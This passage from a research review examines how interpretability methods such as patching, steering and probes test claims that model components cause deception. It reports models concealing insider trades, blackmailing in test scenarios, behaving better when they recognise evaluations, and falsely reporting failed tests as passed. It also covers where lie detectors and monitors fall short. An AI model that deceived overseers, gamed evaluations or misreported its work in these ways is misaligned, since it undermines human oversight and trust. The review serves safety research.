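The experiments use rules to label moves as deceptive. In the card game, a move is deceptive if any card doesn't match the announced rank. The maze rule is looser because it counts every move off the shortest path as deceptive, including honest mistakes.

The four models write out their reasoning before they act. Three are versions of Qwen and Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and the fourth is OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. To find where a model became much more likely to deceive, the researchers kept its reasoning up to a given sentence, let the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how many continuations ended deceptively. They looked for a sentence that raised this share by more than 30 percentage points. Such sentences occurred in 58.2% of the smaller Qwen model's deceptive reasoning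 traces but only 16.0% of GPT-OSS-20B's, so the patching results don't cover deception that develops more gradually.

At each of these points, Merrill and Srivastava had a sentence that led towards deception and an honest continuation of the same text. They ran the model on the deceptive sentence, replaced the outputs of selected heads with those from the honest continuation, and measured how much less probable the deceptive sentence became. They selected the heads by attribution patching on the card game, then used the same heads in the other situations.

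The table shows the percentage reduction in the sentence's average probability per token. The first figure in each cell is for new examples of the card game, and the second is the average for the other situations.

| Model and number of heads | Outputs from the honest branch | Outputs from unrelated deceptive sentences | Random heads in the same layers | Direction towards deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
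| Qwen 7B, 32 heads | 57.6 / 52.8 | 32.5 / 18.7 | 12.4 / 12.8 | 6.3 / 10.8 |
| Qwen 14B, 64 heads | 53.2 / 48.2 | 34.3 / 20.6 | 9.1 / 10.4 | 6.4 / 6.6 |
| Llama 8B, 8 heads | 45.5 / 30.7 | 34.2 / 21.0 | 3.8 / 4.7 | 4.4 / 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, 128 heads | 75.4 / 77.3 | 67.1 / 69.1 | 25.2 / 31.4 | 21.1 / 50.6 |

The random heads show that the choice of heads matters. The unrelated deceptive sentences are a more informative control, because patching in the heads' average outputs on them shouldn't make the model more honest. But doing so also made the original sentence much less probable, and in GPT-OSS-20B the effect was almost the same as that of patching in honest outputs. In that model, even adding a direction that points towards deception halved the per-token probability of the deceptive sentence outside the card game.

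Merrill and Srivastava explain that the measure favours the sentence's own activations, so almost any replacement will reduce its probability, which is also a problem for the main result. Halving the probability of every token makes a 20-token sentence about a million times less likely, but the model may then prefer another sentence that leads to the same deception. The unrelated sentences don't rule this out, because they come from different texts, whereas the honest sentence continues the same text. A better control would take the outputs from a different deceptive continuation of the same text. If those reduced the probability just as much, the heads would be carrying the wording of the sentence rather than the choice to deceive.

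The patch shows what happens to one sentence of reasoning when a component is set to a given value. The steering experiment came closer to measuring deception itself. The researchers averaged the difference between honest and deceptive outputs at the 32 heads of Qwen 7B and added it during the first 50 tokens after a starting point. They used ten starting points with high deception rates in each situation. The share of deceptive continuations fell from 63.0% to 51.9%.

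They consider this a lower bound, since the model could return to deception once the steering stopped. Stronger or longer steering might have a larger effect, but it might also damage the generated text, as in Nyoma's experiment. They planned a comparison with a shuffled direction but give no figure for it in the paper's text, so it is hard to say how much of the 11-point fall would have occurred with any disturbance of these heads.

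### Suppressing evaluation awareness

Developers have used steering to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. In the earlier example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when Anthropic researchers suppressed its awareness of being evaluated. Hua writes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that they used both sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations and vectors from contrasting sentences, such as statements that a scenario is fictional or real. With steering, the model also mentioned being tested less often. Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to the commentary *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case*, misaligned behaviour increased again, especially cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts.

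A team at the UK AI Security Institute tried the same method on GLM-5, a model with public weights, in a scenario where the model can blackmail someone. They also steered with vectors unrelated to tests, including one from the difference between placing a book on the bottom shelf and on the top shelf. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news article, that this vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as one for evaluation awareness. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail. When steered towards the top shelf, the model said it was in a test and didn't blackmail anyone.

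This result makes the increase in blackmail under steering weaker evidence that the model had been behaving well because it suspected a test. The book vector might overlap with evaluation awareness, or many unrelated changes might affect the blackmail rate. The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real gaming of evaluations, but wants more evidence before anyone relies on them.

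Researchers can get such evidence from a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write type hints (notes in Python code about the kind of data a variable holds) more often in evaluations than in deployment. Steering then made it behave in evaluations as it did in deployment. They built the steering vector from the model as it was before this training, so the vector couldn't simply encode the new habit. This is the best evidence so far that researchers can use steering to answer a changed-situation question, because they could compare the model's behaviour under steering with its known behaviour in deployment. The result may not carry over to a model that learned to recognise tests in some other way.

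*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a similar check, with a model that outputs a marker when it takes a prompt to be an evaluation. Adding a statement that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero. Steering with vectors worked less well. The effect of changing the prompt also depended on what the added text said. Saying that the model was deployed reduced the marker much less, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation.

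*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* splits an evaluation-awareness direction into a part for recognising the situation and a part for choosing an action. Nanda and colleagues worry that subtracting such a vector could itself cause misbehaviour, and this could happen if the subtraction changes the part for choosing an action.

### Comparing the designs

The studies differ in where the behaviour comes from, where the new values come from, and what the researchers compared them with.

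| Study | Source of the behaviour | Source of the new values | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | Instruction to lie | Run with an honest instruction | Other layers, and patching in the opposite direction |
| Lim and colleagues | Instruction to keep a secret | The feature's own value, scaled | Other features that had flipped a response |
| Nyoma, Qwen | Instruction to play a role | Average lie minus average honest answer | None for steering |
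| Merrill and Srivastava | Something to gain | Honest continuation of the same text | Random heads, unrelated sentences and a shuffled direction |
| Hua et al. | Training | Vector from the model before that training | Known behaviour in deployment |

Researchers can easily produce many examples of instructed deception, but a component that carries out the instruction may play no part when a model deceives for another reason. Training a model to deceive gives them a known answer to check against, but may create a simpler mechanism than the one they want to study. The situations in *The Point of No Return* are closest to the behaviour that worries developers, but are also the hardest to label.

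Using two continuations of the same text removes many irrelevant differences. Nyoma's role-play prompts differed from the honest questions in length, style and honesty, so the difference between their averages could reflect all three. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends matched statements with reversed labels to rule out effects of sentence form, paraphrases to test whether the wording matters, and comparisons with random directions of the same magnitude.

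A single random direction is not enough as a control, however. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the events in generated stories, and one random direction changed the rate of the target events by 7 to 8 percentage points at the higher strengths, though the intended directions had much larger effects. Using many control directions shows researchers how large an effect to expect by chance. If they use 19, a target direction with no special role will have the largest effect of the 20 only 5% of the time.

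The behaviour must also be common enough for a reduction to be detectable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) steered four Qwen and Olmo models on 1,000 prompts, but the average score was already close to zero without steering. When a score starts that low, failing to reduce it is weak evidence about whether the direction matters.

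## What the claim "this component causes deception" needs as support

Published experiments on deception mostly report how often a model lied, kept a secret or wrote a particular sentence before and after a change to its activations. "This component causes deception" goes well beyond such results because it combines at least seven claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others. Lin and Liu want researchers to say what finding would count against each assumption they rely on, and researchers can do the same for each of these claims.

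| Claim | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is deception | Check that the model has the true answer, then vary whether a false one could mislead anybody | False answers are just as common when they can't mislead |
| Changing the component changes this run | Repeat the logged run with one stated change | The answer stays the same |
| The change works through a route that natural runs use | Keep later activity within its natural range, and compare ordinary runs in which the component's value differs | The effect disappears, or ordinary runs show nothing similar |
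| The effect holds across patching directions and replacement values | Noise, denoise and try several replacements | The effect vanishes or reverses |
| Backups neither hide nor replace the effect | Freeze later components and ablate several together | Another component makes up for the loss |
| The component serves deception in particular | Measure the same change on errors, refusals and ordinary tasks | Those change just as much |
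| The finding predicts unprompted cases | Write down a prediction, then test it where nobody asked for deception | The prediction fails |

Patching can't settle whether the behaviour is deception, because that depends on what the model knows and what makes it answer falsely.

### Error, chance and role-play

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates the problem with two coin flips. The first determines whether a system writes that it will trade on insider information, and the second determines whether it writes that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the system writes that it will make the trade and hide it. The transcript looks deceitful, but the second flip did not depend on the trade or on what the user would believe.

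Shkolnikov defines deceit as an output that misrepresents information the system has, produced with the intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective. The objective may come from somebody else. Four mistakes can lead researchers to see more in an output than it shows:

- **Deferred commitment:** taking a later report of a choice as evidence that the model had already made it.
- **Selection misattribution:** taking a sampled answer for the one the model favoured.
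- **Utility misattribution:** taking a preference for a false answer for a preference for misleading somebody.
- **Emergence misattribution:** taking a strategy that came from the prompt or the training data for one that the model developed by itself.

Shkolnikov tested for these mistakes in two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, mostly by reading the probabilities of possible answers instead of sampling answers.

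In a guessing game, the prompt listed ten options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When a later question asked for the choice, the answers ranged across all ten options. The model couldn't have been recalling a choice, because every run had the same transcript, and therefore the same internal state, until that question. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models assigned about 99.9% probability to option 8. When a model had sampled a choice that stayed in the transcript, its later answers matched that choice about 99% of the time. The answers almost stopped changing once there was a choice to remember, although Luo and colleagues had interpreted changing answers in such games as drifting beliefs. A patch that changes which option the model names in the original game therefore doesn't expose or correct a lie, because the model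 had no earlier choice to misreport.

The second experiment used an equipment log with twenty entries and yes/no questions about it, such as whether more than five entries recorded a warning. The models usually gave the true answer a higher probability, but sampling sometimes picked the false one. The sampler drops unlikely tokens before it draws, so a false answer was possible in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false. When Shkolnikov used a random selector that ignored the model's probabilities, about 53% of the answers were false.

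The stock-trading experiments come closest to deception. They rebuild a scenario by Scheurer and colleagues in which Alpha, an automated trader, receives a tip about a merger and buys shares. The purchase is already in the transcript, and the model only has to answer Alpha's manager, Amy, who asks whether Alpha had inside information. The measure is the concealing answer's share of the probability,

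$$q_D = \frac{P(D)}{P(D) + P(T)},$$

where $D$ is the deceptive answer and $T$ the truthful one.

In one version, Amy knows only what the report tells her. In the other, she has already seen the tip, so a denial can hardly mislead her. When the answer had no effect on profits, $q_D$ was higher in the first version, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. An ordinary error wouldn't explain this difference, since the tip, the trade and the true answer are the same in both versions.

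However, these averages combine very different results for different questions. When admitting the tip meant answering "Yes", Amy's ignorance raised concealment by 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen. When it meant answering "No", as when she asks whether the merger was unknown to Alpha, the increases were 8 points and 1 point. The sentence that informs Amy also repeats that Alpha heard about the merger early, so it may just remind the model of the true answer. Shkolnikov's follow-up, which used new wording and matched control sentences to try to isolate the effect of Amy's beliefs, was inconclusive. In the first run, the models failed checks on whether they had understood the set-up, and in the second they didn't clearly register the version in which Amy knew part of the story. The original result is good evidence that information about the recipient can shift a model's preference, but weaker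 evidence that the model prefers to conceal the tip *because* this would mislead her.

The role of profit is even less clear. Telling Alpha to maximise returns raised concealment by 12 points in Gemma and 9 in Qwen when concealment protected the profits, and still raised it by 3 and 4 points when concealment forfeited them. A consistent profit-maximiser would conceal less in the second case, but so might a model that understood the rule, and the models had failed the checks on these payoffs. In an exploratory variant, the prompt called Alpha fictional and gave the model its own score. That score shifted concealment by about 6 points in Gemma and 11 in Qwen, compared with 1 and 3 for Alpha's profits.

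The last experiment examined where the strategy came from. One prompt gave Alpha a reason to hide the tip, and another added an instruction to present the trade as the result of public analysis. The instruction raised $q_D$ by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. When the models reasoned first, and Shkolnikov cut the reasoning off before it revealed an answer, the differences were 36 and 29 points. A motive alone therefore did not have the same effect as a motive with an instruction, but the models could still have learned from their training data that traders hide insider tips.

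All of these experiments change the prompt, not a component. Researchers can use them to check whether there is any deception to attribute to a component.

### How much the definition should demand

Whether a model deceives should be kept separate from where its objective came from. Everything a language model does comes from its training and its inputs, so a test that excluded objectives from either source could never find deception. People also get goals from their upbringing and employers, and someone who lies on the boss's orders is still lying. Shkolnikov's definition of deceit allows for this, and requires the objective to be the system's own only for claims about *agency*.

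A change in the probability of a lie is better evidence of deception than which answer ranks first. Suppose a model gives a lie a probability of 10% when the recipient knows the truth and 40% when she doesn't. The truthful answer ranks first both times, so each sampled lie might look like chance, but the model lies four times as often when the lie can work.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use examples to distinguish levels of deception. A stick insect misleads predators by how it looks. A dog that whines at the door to be let out to play may have learned only that whining works. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. To tell the dog's kind of deception from the poker player's, one can change what the target believes and see whether the behaviour changes too. Shkolnikov did this with Amy.

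Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the lower levels can also do harm. A chatbot that flatters a delusional user is dangerous whether or not it intends anything. But developers can measure flattery in its behaviour and train it away, whereas a strategic deceiver might work against such tests. The demanding definition is therefore useful for strategic deception, though it is stricter than many other cases require.

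A less demanding target is the knowing falsehood, a statement the model believes is false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses this target to avoid questions about intent. It accepts three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: the context plainly states it, the model says it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or the model could hardly have succeeded in training without believing it.

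Training is the least certain of these. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model fine-tuned to call the sky green may have come to believe it or may only have learned a reflex. They trained models to assume that the user is a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. To check for the belief, they asked for translations into languages such as French, where a past participle can reveal the speaker's gender. Their models based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the trained assumption in 78% of these tests.

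Role-play is hard to classify under either definition. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing a secret service agent with a breach to hide, added stage directions such as "I snap to attention", which suggests it was writing fiction. Smith and colleagues doubt that this is deception. They also found that telling a model it was Qwen seemed to change what it took to be true, so its false answers may have been sincere. By contrast, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts a falsehood told in character as a lie if the default assistant would say otherwise, because users are exposed to the same false content. Researchers should therefore state which rule they used to label responses as deceptive.

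One objection to looking for a component at all is that a model could deceive without having one that serves deception. Smith and colleagues treat a model as having a belief to the extent that this assumption predicts its behaviour. A chess program can regularly play a certain kind of attack without any part of it representing that attack, because a general search produces each move. If a model can deceive in a similar way, failing to find a component that serves deception is poor evidence that the model is honest.

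### A head that halves the rate of false reports

The numbers in this example are invented. A model runs software tests and reports the results to a manager. The prompt contains the test log and mentions that the manager is hoping for good news. In 400 of 1,000 runs where the tests failed, the model reports that they passed. Researchers replace the output of one attention head, H, with its average over these prompts, and the number of false reports drops to 200. Each indented sentence below is the strongest claim the evidence supports at that point.

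> On these 1,000 prompts, replacing head H's output with its average halves the number of false reports.

The researchers first ask the model what the log says, without mentioning a manager. It answers correctly for 380 of the 400 logs it had misreported, so misreading explains few of the false reports. They then vary whether the manager has seen the log. To avoid the problem with Amy, both versions of the prompt repeat that the tests failed. The model makes false reports in 38% of runs when the manager hasn't seen the log and in 14% when she has. With head H ablated, the rates are 19% and 12%. If the ablation had halved false reports in both cases, the second rate would have fallen to 7%.

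> The model misreports logs that it can read, mostly when the manager hasn't seen them, and head H matters mainly in those cases.

Next they repeat the original 1,000 runs with the ablation, using the same random draws. The ablation corrects 230 of the 400 false reports, including the one in run 17, but makes 30 of the 600 true ones false.

> In run 17, the model would have reported the failure if head H had output this average.

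To check whether the ablation acts through an unnatural route, they repeat it while keeping later neurons within their normal ranges. The rate of false reports is 21%, compared with 20% in the original ablation. This check can miss pathways in which only the combination of values is unusual, so they also look at ordinary runs in which head H's output happens to be close to its average. False reports occur in 24% of these runs, which fits the ablation result, although these runs may differ from others in other ways.

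> The effect doesn't seem to depend on abnormal activity, and unaltered runs show a similar pattern.

The size of the effect depends on what replaces the head's output. On the original prompts, zero ablation reduces the rate of false reports from 40% to 12%, but the optimal constant reduces it only to 28%. Patching in the head's output from the informed-manager prompt reduces false reports to an uninformed manager from 38% to 25%. The reverse patch raises false reports to an informed manager only from 14% to 17%, so the head is important for maintaining the behaviour but can't do much to produce it.

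> Replacing head H's output reduces the rate by 12 to 28 points, but supplying that output hardly raises the rate when the manager has seen the log.

A search for backups finds head G. Ablating G alone reduces the rate from 40% to 38%, but ablating G and H together reduces it to 6%. The separate reductions add up to 22 points, but the joint reduction is 34, so each head partly makes up for the loss of the other.

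> Heads H and G both contribute to the false reports, and testing either alone understates what they do together.

### Separating deception from its usual companions

Research on lie detectors shows that other properties can easily be mistaken for deception. Von Klinski and colleagues tested existing probes (classifiers trained on activations) on data where truth conflicts with some other property. In one test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The wrong answer, "[11]", follows the formatting instruction, while the right one, "(13)", doesn't. On Llama 3.3 70B, every earlier probe but one rated the wrong answers as more truthful, and the exception failed a different test. Those probes had partly learned to detect disobedience. A new probe, trained on examples where obeying meant stating a falsehood, passed all the tests.

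The wording of an answer can also mislead researchers. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers from the same Llama model, all worded "I do not know the answer." Directions based on deceptive role-play separated the lies from the honest answers no better than random directions did. A direction contrasting answerable with unanswerable questions separated identically worded lies and honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions can distinguish the instructions even when the response makes no claim that could be a lie.

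An ablation needs similar controls, because head H might promote the word "passed", make the model follow the hint about good news, or help it withhold things in general. In another set of runs (again with invented numbers), the tests passed but the manager hopes they failed, so that she can cancel the project. Ablating head H reduces false reports of failure from 30% to 16%, so the head does more than promote the word "passed". The ablation barely changes the model's accuracy in reading logs (from 95% to 94%) or its ability to follow formatting instructions. Ablating other heads in the same layer, one at a time, never reduces false reports by more than 4 points. But ablating head H also lowers the model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 90% to 68%.

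Head H contributes to false reports in both directions and to refusals, so it may help the model withhold information for several purposes.

A deployed model may deceive without a hint that the manager wants good news, so that case needs its own test. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared spontaneous and instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B. In the spontaneous cases, the scenario gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. Subtracting a direction derived from instructed deception turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, and subtracting one derived from spontaneous deception did so for 86%. This suggests that findings about instructed deception can apply to spontaneous deception. But subtracting random directions also turned an average of 35% of the fabrications into honest answers, so a study without that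 control would have exaggerated the result. The sample was also small, as 97% and 86% would fit 28 and 25 cases out of 29.

In the worked case, the researchers remove the hint and give the model other reporting tasks, such as summarising customer complaints. They predict in advance that ablating head H will prevent at least a third of false reports. The model makes 100 false reports in 5,000 runs without the ablation and 88 with it. The prediction required a drop of at least 34, and chance could easily produce the drop of 12.

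> Head H contributes to false reports when the prompt says that the manager wants good news, but there is no good evidence that it does so otherwise.

### What a monitor, an edit and an accusation require

A monitor only has to flag runs that deserve a closer look, so head H wouldn't need to cause anything. Its output would need to predict false reports in new, unprompted cases without too many false alarms. Cooney and colleagues call this the "weak hope" for lie detectors, which could be useful even if they respond to misbehaviour in general. Predicting new cases is still hard. Three detectors with a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies scored only 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues later did much better on most of these models, with more varied training data and larger probes.

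Monitoring and intervention may work best at different positions. Luikham found that a probe at the last token of the prompt could barely detect spontaneous deception (balanced accuracy 0.53), but directions taken from that position worked best for steering.

Developers who plan to edit a component need to know what that particular edit will do. They have to test the replacement value they plan to use, look for backups, measure the side effects and try the edited model on unprompted cases. If they want fewer false reports, they needn't decide whether those reports count as deception. An edit that works through an unnatural route may be acceptable if it works reliably, though its effect on new inputs is harder to predict. Ablating head H would be a bad edit because it weakens refusals and hardly helps when the hint is absent.

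Joshi and colleagues make the related point that how precisely a method must recover a concept depends on the task. A yes/no classifier needs only a representation in which a straight boundary separates the two classes. Steering needs the right group of dimensions, which may contain several related concepts. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating it from everything else.

A claim that the model intended to deceive needs the strongest evidence about behaviour and may need none about components. To say that the model meant to mislead its manager in run 17, researchers would have to show that it had read the run's log correctly, that its report wasn't a chance result of sampling, and that it would have reported the failure if the manager had already seen the log. Activity in head H would add little evidence, because that head is also involved in refusals.

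Cooney and colleagues use "strong hope" for the idea that detectors could support confident claims about beliefs, for example that there is at least a 95% chance that a model doesn't believe it has a particular goal. They consider this far out of reach for the detectors they tested. They say it would be valuable because a single harmful act may be a mistake that won't recur, while evidence of a harmful goal is a reason to expect more such acts. To claim that the goal was the model's own, researchers would also have to show where it came from, which none of Shkolnikov's experiments could establish.
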